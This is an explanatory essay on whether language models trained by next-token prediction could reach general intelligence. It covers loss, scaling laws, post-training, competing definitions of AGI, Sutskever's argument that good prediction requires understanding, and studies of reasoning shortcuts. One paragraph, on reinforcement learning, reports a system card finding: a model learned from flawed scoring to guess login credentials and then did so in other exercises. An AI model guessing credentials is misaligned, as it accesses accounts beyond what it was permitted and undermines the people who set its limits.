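# Whether language models trained on text could acquire general intelligence, and the argument from the brain's complexity

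## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training such programs to predict text on a very large scale, then training them further. Some people expect this approach to lead to general intelligence, meaning roughly the competence of a capable human across many kinds of task, including new ones. Some expect it to go on to produce superintelligence, well above the best humans in nearly every field, and others think it will achieve neither. The dispute is about what these systems can learn and do, not whether they are conscious.

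### Predicting the next token

The basic idea predates any computer that could make much use of it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the American mathematician Claude Shannon studied how far a message can be compressed, which depends on how predictable it is. To show how much of English is predictable, he built a series of random processes that imitate it more and more closely, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Picking every symbol with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Next he picked letters by their frequency in English, so that E came up 12% of the time and W 2%. Then he took account of the preceding letter, and then of the preceding two, which gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". He then switched to whole words, and choosing each one by how often it follows the word before it produced a passage that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK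 ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

Shannon observed that his samples read reasonably well over about twice as many letters or words as each process took into account. The obvious next step is to use more preceding words, perhaps five or five hundred, but counting sequences is not enough to do this, because most sequences of even a few words have never occurred before. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives the example "tickled an echidna", for which Google found no match when he was writing. A model that only counted phrases would give it a probability of zero. A useful predictor therefore has to generalise from the sequences in its training text to ones that are not in it.

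Modern language models do this with a neural network, a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Nearly all of them use a design known as the transformer. The network reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and often parts of words. Williamson splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, the animal alone taking up three: "ech", "id" and "na". Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and the resulting score is the loss:

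loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually appears, given all the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

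The word "echidna" has three tokens, "ech", "id" and "na". To use invented probabilities, a model might give "ech" a probability of 0.001 after "I've never tickled an", then give "id" 0.8 and "na" 0.99. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 6.91, 0.22 and 0.01, and their average is 2.38. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first token, because few English words begin with "ech" and the rest is easy to predict once it appears. If an earlier paragraph described a visit to an Australian wildlife park, a better model might use that to raise the probability of "ech" to 0.2, which would lower that token's loss to 1.61 and the average to 0.61. Training consists of a great many small improvements of this sort. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the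 loss.

Before training, a transformer's output is close to random. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer at successive points in its training on Shakespeare, all prompted with "to be or not". After 200 steps it produced a jumble of letters, after 1,000 mostly real words and a speaker's name in capitals, and after 2,400 a passable imitation of Shakespeare. The sequence looks much like Shannon's, except that nobody specified the stages by hand.

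Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers enlarge the network and train it on more text. They usually take the form

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. L∞ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable, while the other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite training.

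Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. They concluded that existing large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. This is decent evidence that lower loss tends to go with greater ability, though it compares only a handful of models.

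The returns diminish. If α were one third, halving the second term would take eight times as many parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as researchers extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones. Williamson adds that there is little theoretical understanding of where the laws come from. L measures prediction, and the formula does not specify which abilities appear at which loss. Much of the argument about general intelligence concerns that relationship between loss and abilities.

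### From base model to assistant

Everything described so far is part of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which produces a base model. Williamson suggests thinking of a base model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, about as likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish as the part of the internet it is imitating.

Few people have used a base model, but the journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated one in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She installed the base version of GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", then added that this person had entered Congress in 1887. Rutherford B. Hayes, the president in 1880, did neither. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter,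 the model continued the request as more text instead of following it, and produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents.

GPT-2 did not answer because, in the text it learned from, a fragment like Piper's is seldom followed by an answer. Any pure text predictor is liable to do the same. It invented the history in large part because it is a small model, as Piper acknowledges when she calls it a very weak predictor. A larger base model holds far more accurate information, and users can often retrieve it by writing the prompt as a quiz with the first few answers filled in.

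Developers use post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, to make such tricks unnecessary. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect whether a person preferred the answer or whether a program ran correctly. Williamson credits post-training with turning a raw predictor into a model that can write code that often compiles, and notes that the leading laboratories keep many details secret.

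Piper thinks the label "next-token predictor" misleads people about ChatGPT and its rivals. A reader commenting on her article objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since the network still produces one probability distribution per token. But after post-training, those probabilities no longer estimate how a document would continue, and instead favour the kinds of output that scored well during that training. They also disagree about the source of the model's ability, with Piper attributing almost all the intelligent behaviour to the later stages and the reader placing almost all the information in the base model. Neither offers a measurement, and both could be partly right, since a model can contain information without being able to use it on request.

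### What current systems learn from besides text

"Trained on text" was a fair description of GPT-2 but no longer covers the leading systems of late 2026. European Union law now requires developers to summarise their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Each figure is the highest range available on the official form, so the true amounts could be far larger. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, gave OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

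The hours of audio and video also somewhat overstate how much of the training data was not text, because OpenAI used part of that material as transcripts, captions or descriptions. Other developers report a similar mixture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists text, code, images, audio and video in the pretraining data. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a Chinese model trained on text and images together from pretraining onwards, with reinforcement learning later applied to both.

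Reinforcement learning is arguably the bigger change, because it lets a model learn from something other than what people have written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how models trained this way write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and, over training, get better at trying different strategies and catching their own mistakes. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools. The model writes a command, a separate program runs it, and the result comes back as new input. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then practised in real and simulated environments.

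This kind of practice teaches whatever the scoring rewards, which is not always what the developers wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some exercises in operating a computer accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that the model then guessed credentials in other exercises too. The model could learn this behaviour from the scoring even if no document it was trained on contained it.

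### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the public argument runs together claims that need different evidence.

The narrow claim is that predicting text, with no other kind of training or data, is enough for general intelligence. The broad claim is that systems that start as text predictors can reach it after further training with rewards, tools or images. Anyone who accepts the narrow claim should have little trouble with the broad one. But someone could accept only the broad claim, believing that pure prediction falls short of general intelligence and that reinforcement learning supplies what is missing.

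So the achievements of a system like GPT-6 Astra support the broad claim but are much weaker evidence for the narrow one. A clean test of the narrow claim would need a base model trained only on human writing, and such models are getting harder to find among the most advanced systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's training data includes synthetic material from its own earlier models. Those models had been through reinforcement learning, so a new model can now pick up some of the effects of that training from ordinary-looking text.

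A third claim is that no artificial neural network could ever reach general intelligence, however it is trained. If that is true, the narrow and broad claims are both false. Many sceptics about language models do not go that far. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame next-token prediction for many of the models' most persistent weaknesses, including poor long-term planning. Their remedies include predicting several tokens at once and drafting a plan before writing, both of which still use neural networks. They suggest that the transformer itself may be sound and that the problem is making it express everything one token at a time. Such an objection counts against the narrow claim but does not support the third.

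Three arguments recur in this dispute, and two of them depend on a comparison with the brain. The brain works largely through nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. The strength of these synapses changes with learning, and a neural network's parameters play a loosely similar role.

1. Good prediction demands understanding: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known proponent of the view that a system can predict text really well only by grasping whatever lies behind the text.

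2. The brain is itself a prediction machine: on a theory known as predictive processing, brains work by constantly predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors, so a machine that learns by prediction is learning in broadly the way we do.

3. The brain is too complex to match: it has so many neurons and synapses, each so intricate, that present-day models are far too simple to equal what it does.

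## What would count as general intelligence

People who disagree about whether language models can reach general intelligence often mean different things by it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the phrase independently in 2001. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the many definitions that followed by which tasks count and by whether a system must already do them or only be able to learn them.

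### Success in every possible environment

Legg and another theorist, Marcus Hutter, gave the most mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for the common core of ten existing definitions, most of them by psychologists, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent can be anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to them, sending back observations and a reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent keeps the coins if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in every such environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

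Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.

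Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

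Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it does well only at chess, a complex environment that carries very little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, would get the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, but they suggested that some learning algorithms might compare well with humans, since much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses.

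Nobody can compute K in general, so a real test could only approximate Υ. The formula could rank two systems, but it gives no score above which a system counts as generally intelligent.

### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks AI researchers have spent too long measuring skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program, however, may play well only because its developers built in the right knowledge or gave it unlimited practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concludes that the only task that can demonstrate intelligence is acquiring new skills across a broad range.

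He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it knows or assumes at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before. If two systems have similar priors and similar amounts of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A language model's exam results are hard to interpret by this definition, because a high mark might reflect the enormous amount of text the model was trained on more than an ability to learn.

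Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation means coping with unforeseen situations across a wide area of activity. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 the only examples he knew of were biological. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks.

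Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on human beings. Chollet thinks this is a mistake, because any measure needs a definite range of tasks and the human range is the only one we can approach meaningfully. He admits that this range is limited. For instance, people are good at finding the shortest route between a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

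### Scoring models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also compares systems with humans, but by what they can do rather than how efficiently they learned. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human test results. The abilities are grouped into ten domains, each worth 10 points. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as filling in the missing letter in "do_r" or recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day.

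| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

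Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. It still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A user can paste an earlier conversation into a new one, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that disguises the weakness. The leading systems of late 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT-5, so its score of 57 is out of date as a measure of the best systems.

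The equal weights are open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get 9 points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total.

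They also leave out movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its limbs and sensors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory domains from the underlying human model.

Burnell and colleagues draw the boundary differently, listing ten faculties that include attention, social cognition and "generation", which covers movement as well as speech and text. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. They do not propose an overall score. So far they have drawn such profiles only for hypothetical systems, partly because there is a lack of good tests for attention, learning and social cognition.

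### The argument that it has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from computer science, linguistics and philosophy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

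1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

2. We should judge machines by the same standard.

3. Current language models show breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each) that would satisfy us in a person.

Conclusion: current language models have general intelligence.

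Erika Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego sets out three tiers of evidence for the third premise. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what passing the Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues placed the leading models of early 2026 in the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because few humans reach it.

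Much of the essay is about what general intelligence does not require. It argues that perfection is unnecessary, since people have false memories and experts make mistakes, and that a human-like design is unnecessary, since the brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. The essay also denies that a body is needed. It points out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio.

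They even set aside how fast a system learns, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet designed his definition to separate skill from intelligence, and by his measure the faster learner is more intelligent if the two had similar priors. I expect most of the remaining disagreement about current models to be about whether learning speed should count.

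Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about the essay. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Chen and colleagues could reply that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but that claim needs an argument, which the Hawking example does not provide.

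Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible input and have no intelligence. This shows that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, because such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. Language models are far smaller and can handle phrases that nobody has written before, so they cannot be working as tables of that kind.

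*Nature* later published a reply that makes a related point. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes and compare them by their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box, because we do not fully understand how it produces behaviour and have no rival explanation to intelligence. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already explains the output, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

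That standard looks too strict. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists could explain everything people do in terms of nerve cells. We can also know the training objective and still know little about what the finished network computes, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says in Johnson's article that nobody understands why these systems succeeded. But Vannacci is right that the comparison is not perfectly symmetrical. What we know about a system's origins affects what we can conclude from its behaviour, just as a perfect exam paper is weaker evidence of ability if the student had seen the questions.

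Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, makes a more testable objection. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he says that claims like the one in *Nature* confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks could settle whether he is right, at least for that model.

### Whether humans are general

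Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop the word "general". They argue that evolution specialised humans for a narrow set of tasks, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better than he does.

When LeCun's side made this argument in public earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

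They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They don't define "useful", and although they object to human benchmarks, their definition uses human performance as one.

The argument about the word seems to me mostly correct but not very damaging. Chollet had already conceded that human generality is limited, and a machine that matched it would be just as important under another name. The new term also isn't a replacement for AGI, because exceeding humans at every human task is much harder than matching a capable human.

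### Superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A 2023 Google DeepMind scheme grades performance and generality independently. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scheme rates a general system "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A general system that outperforms everyone is "superhuman" and counts as artificial superintelligence.

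A system can also outperform every human at one task without being superintelligent, or even generally intelligent. In its version of the scheme, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

### Proving theorems without being able to drive

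On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Two days later, Elon Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not name a model or give specific evidence.

LeCun replied the same day, in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026). He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet developers with billions of hours of training data had still not built a level-5 autonomous car, which needs no human help in any conditions. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

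Suppose one system had this profile. It proves major theorems and does well at most work on a computer, but it cannot drive in all conditions or control a useful household robot. The definitions disagree about it:

| Standard | Result for this profile |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Undecided. There is no pass mark, and mathematics and driving are both complex environments with tiny weights |
| Chollet | Not shown. The proof alone is no evidence of efficient learning, and the missing abilities are his examples of a level below generality |
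| Hendrycks and colleagues | Could pass. Motor skills do not count, but memory, vision and the other domains do |
| Burnell and colleagues | Probably fails to reach the human median on every faculty, if the tests include movement |
| Chen and colleagues | Passes |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Fails, unless it could quickly learn to outdo humans at driving and housework |
| Superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Not shown. The proof covers one domain out of virtually all |

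Musk's conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale in 2025, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. An argument from Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, might support the conclusion. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he said the proof was harder than the intellectual work in nearly every other field, and concluded that models lack specialised knowledge and know-how in those fields, not raw intelligence.

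This assumes that intellectual tasks can be ranked on something like a single scale of difficulty, and that a system that can handle tasks near the top can also handle everything below them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects this view and expects AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Driving looks like a good example.

LeCun's comparison has weaknesses too. One user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and under Chollet's definition we would have to count that experience. Another pointed out that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers. Level 5 is also a stricter standard than we apply to teenagers, who cannot drive safely in all conditions either.

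Still, driving is an awkward case for anyone who excludes physical tasks. A robot may fail at housework because its hands are clumsy, but a car's controls are simple and computers can already operate them. The remaining difficulty is largely in perception and judgement, which are mental abilities under any of these definitions.

The definition therefore affects how much of the dispute about language models is still open. The broad claim is already true by Chen and colleagues' standard, but by Chollet's it depends on how efficiently current systems learn things that are new to them.

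## Whether predicting text well requires understanding it

Ilya Sutskever argued that it does in March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put it to him that a text predictor might only ever match people. Sutskever replied that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Set out in steps, his argument runs:

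1. People living in a world produce text, and what they write depends on facts about them and about that world.

2. The best possible prediction of a text uses knowledge of whatever produced it.

3. Training pushes a model towards the best possible prediction.

Conclusion: training pushes a model towards knowledge of people and the world.

He gave an example that month in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which Thompson (2023) transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. On the last page of a complicated detective novel, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. If there are eight suspects, a model that could tell only that a name was coming might give each of them a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08. A model that worked out the answer from the clues and gave the right name a probability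 of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11.

Williamson compares two missing tokens. One is in the opening of a 1909 book about algebra, which introduces a monkey called Genius. A reader can only make reasonable guesses about that token. The other is in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can tell from the surrounding paragraph that the token must be a symbol for a point, and someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding.

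In both examples, understanding is clearly a good way to predict. Sutskever's argument also requires that no other method works as well and that training will produce understanding.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The loss that training lowers has two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

- p is the true distribution: how likely each continuation really is, given the text so far.
- q is the distribution the model assigns.
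- H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is.
- D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] is the divergence, the extra loss from using q when the truth is p.

Training cannot change the entropy, which is the L∞ of the scaling laws. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A model can therefore lower its expected loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones. With natural logarithms, all these quantities are measured in nats.

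Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calculates how much a model's loss rises when it misses a distinction. Suppose two kinds of passage are equally common, and the next token is A nine times in ten after the first kind and B nine times in ten after the second. A model that cannot tell them apart can do no better than give A and B equal probability, for a loss of 0.693 nats. A model that can tell them apart can reach the entropy, 0.325 nats. Any model that treats the two kinds of passage alike therefore has a loss at least 0.368 nats above the entropy.

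The rigorous core of Sutskever's argument is that if a fact about the source of a text affects what comes next, a model that ignores it will predict less well. But ignoring facts that make no difference to the text doesn't make predictions worse. In another of Chedid's examples, someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands on A 80% of the time, the other on B 80% of the time. After A, A, B, the ideal predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the first coin and 0.68 to the next toss being A. It is in effect working out which coin is in use, but it needs to store only how many more As than Bs have come up, not the order of the tosses.

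Sutskever often puts the argument in terms of compression, which is mathematically the same task as prediction. If a model gives a symbol a probability of 1/8, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in 3 bits. In general, a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a model's total loss on a text is almost exactly the length of the compressed file. Conversely, a compressor implies a set of probabilities, since shorter codes correspond to more likely texts. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that Sutskever built a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley around this idea. He had told Huang that compressing data really well means extracting all the secrets hidden in it.

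The digits of π are a simple case. Each digit appears about a tenth of the time with no visible pattern, so a predictor that relies on frequencies has a loss of 2.30 nats per digit. A program that calculates π has a loss of zero and needs only a few lines of code.

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is the theoretical limit of this approach. It considers every program whose output begins with the text so far, and gives the shorter ones more weight:

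M(x) = Σ 2^(−|g|), summed over every program g whose output begins with x

weight given to y coming next = M(xy) / M(x)

Here |g| is the length of the program in bits, counting only the bits it needs to produce x. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments in a similar way. Chedid explains that Solomonoff's predictor is ideal because its total loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the loss of a predictor that knows the source from the start, however long the text becomes. This holds for any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the limit is roughly 1,000 bits.

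In theory, a perfect general-purpose predictor exists. It weighs the mechanisms, expressed as programs, that could have produced the text. No computer can run it, because no procedure can determine for every program whether that program will eventually output the text.

### Rare abilities barely move the loss

The loss is an average over all tokens, so training puts little pressure on a model to acquire an ability that seldom matters. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and a model without it loses an extra 5 nats there. That is a serious failure, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 0.006 instead of 0.9. Averaged over the whole text, it costs

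5 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 nats per token

This difference is 0.025% of a loss of 2 nats. A model without the ability could make up for it by raising the probability of every correct token slightly, for instance from 0.2000 to 0.2001. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different abilities, and a reader couldn't tell from a graph of the loss that one of them lacked this ability.

Scaling can help a model learn the ability. A training run the size of Kimi K2's, with 15.5 trillion tokens, would include about 1.5 billion tokens where the ability mattered, which is plenty to learn from. A larger network also has more room for rare skills once it has learned the common patterns, and those skills make up a growing share of the improvement still available. But unless the mixture of text changes, the ability still improves prediction by only 0.0005 nats per token, however large the model.

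Lacking the ability keeps a model's loss at least 0.0005 nats above the entropy, so the loss alone can prove that a model has the ability only if it is closer than that. Suppose the scaling-law penalty for a finite number of parameters is 0.1 nats, and the exponent α is one third. Reducing that penalty to 0.0005 nats means dividing it by 200, which takes 200³, or 8 million, times as many parameters. A model might learn the ability with far fewer.

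How much an ability improves prediction depends on how specialised it is. The criminal's name may be a single token in a long novel, but keeping track of who was where and who is lying helps to predict thousands of other tokens. Developers can also change the mix of training text, or train a skill directly after pretraining. If they add enough mathematical proofs for a skill to matter on one token in 100, lacking it raises the average loss by 0.05 nats.

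### Shortcuts that also predict well

A model may be able to name the criminal without following the clues, because its training data included a summary of the plot or because it learned that the culprit is usually the least likely suspect. The AGI Friday newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a simpler example. An old Llama model from Facebook, asked how many faces each half of a cube has if you cut the cube in two, answered three, which is half of six. The correct answer for a straight cut down the middle is six.

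In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict where shortcuts like this would show up, based on the task the models were trained to do. They expected a system built to predict internet text to do better at tasks that are common online. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks with only one correct answer, where probability should not matter.

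One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when they gave it the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when they asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

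| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (answer is a likely sentence) | 13% (answer is unlikely text) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (answer is a likely sentence) | 53% (answer is unlikely text) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (input is a likely sentence) | 11% (input is unlikely text) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |

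The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models. It claims only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. Most of the tests used simple prompts that did not ask the model to reason step by step.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason better. It did about as well on the rare versions of the original tasks as on the common ones. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was also better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse once every word in the list began with the same letter.

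Other researchers found similar patterns in 2025. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o decoded English words perfectly with a shift of 3, which is a common choice, but only 68% of the time with a shift of 9. *CipherBank* reports that models decode familiar kinds of text more accurately, apparently because they guess plausible language instead of strictly applying the rule.

None of those results describes the best models of late 2026, but researchers have also tested more recent models for shortcuts in everyday reasoning. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer may come from a shortcut, since a model that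 always prefers driving would also get it right. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the correct choice.

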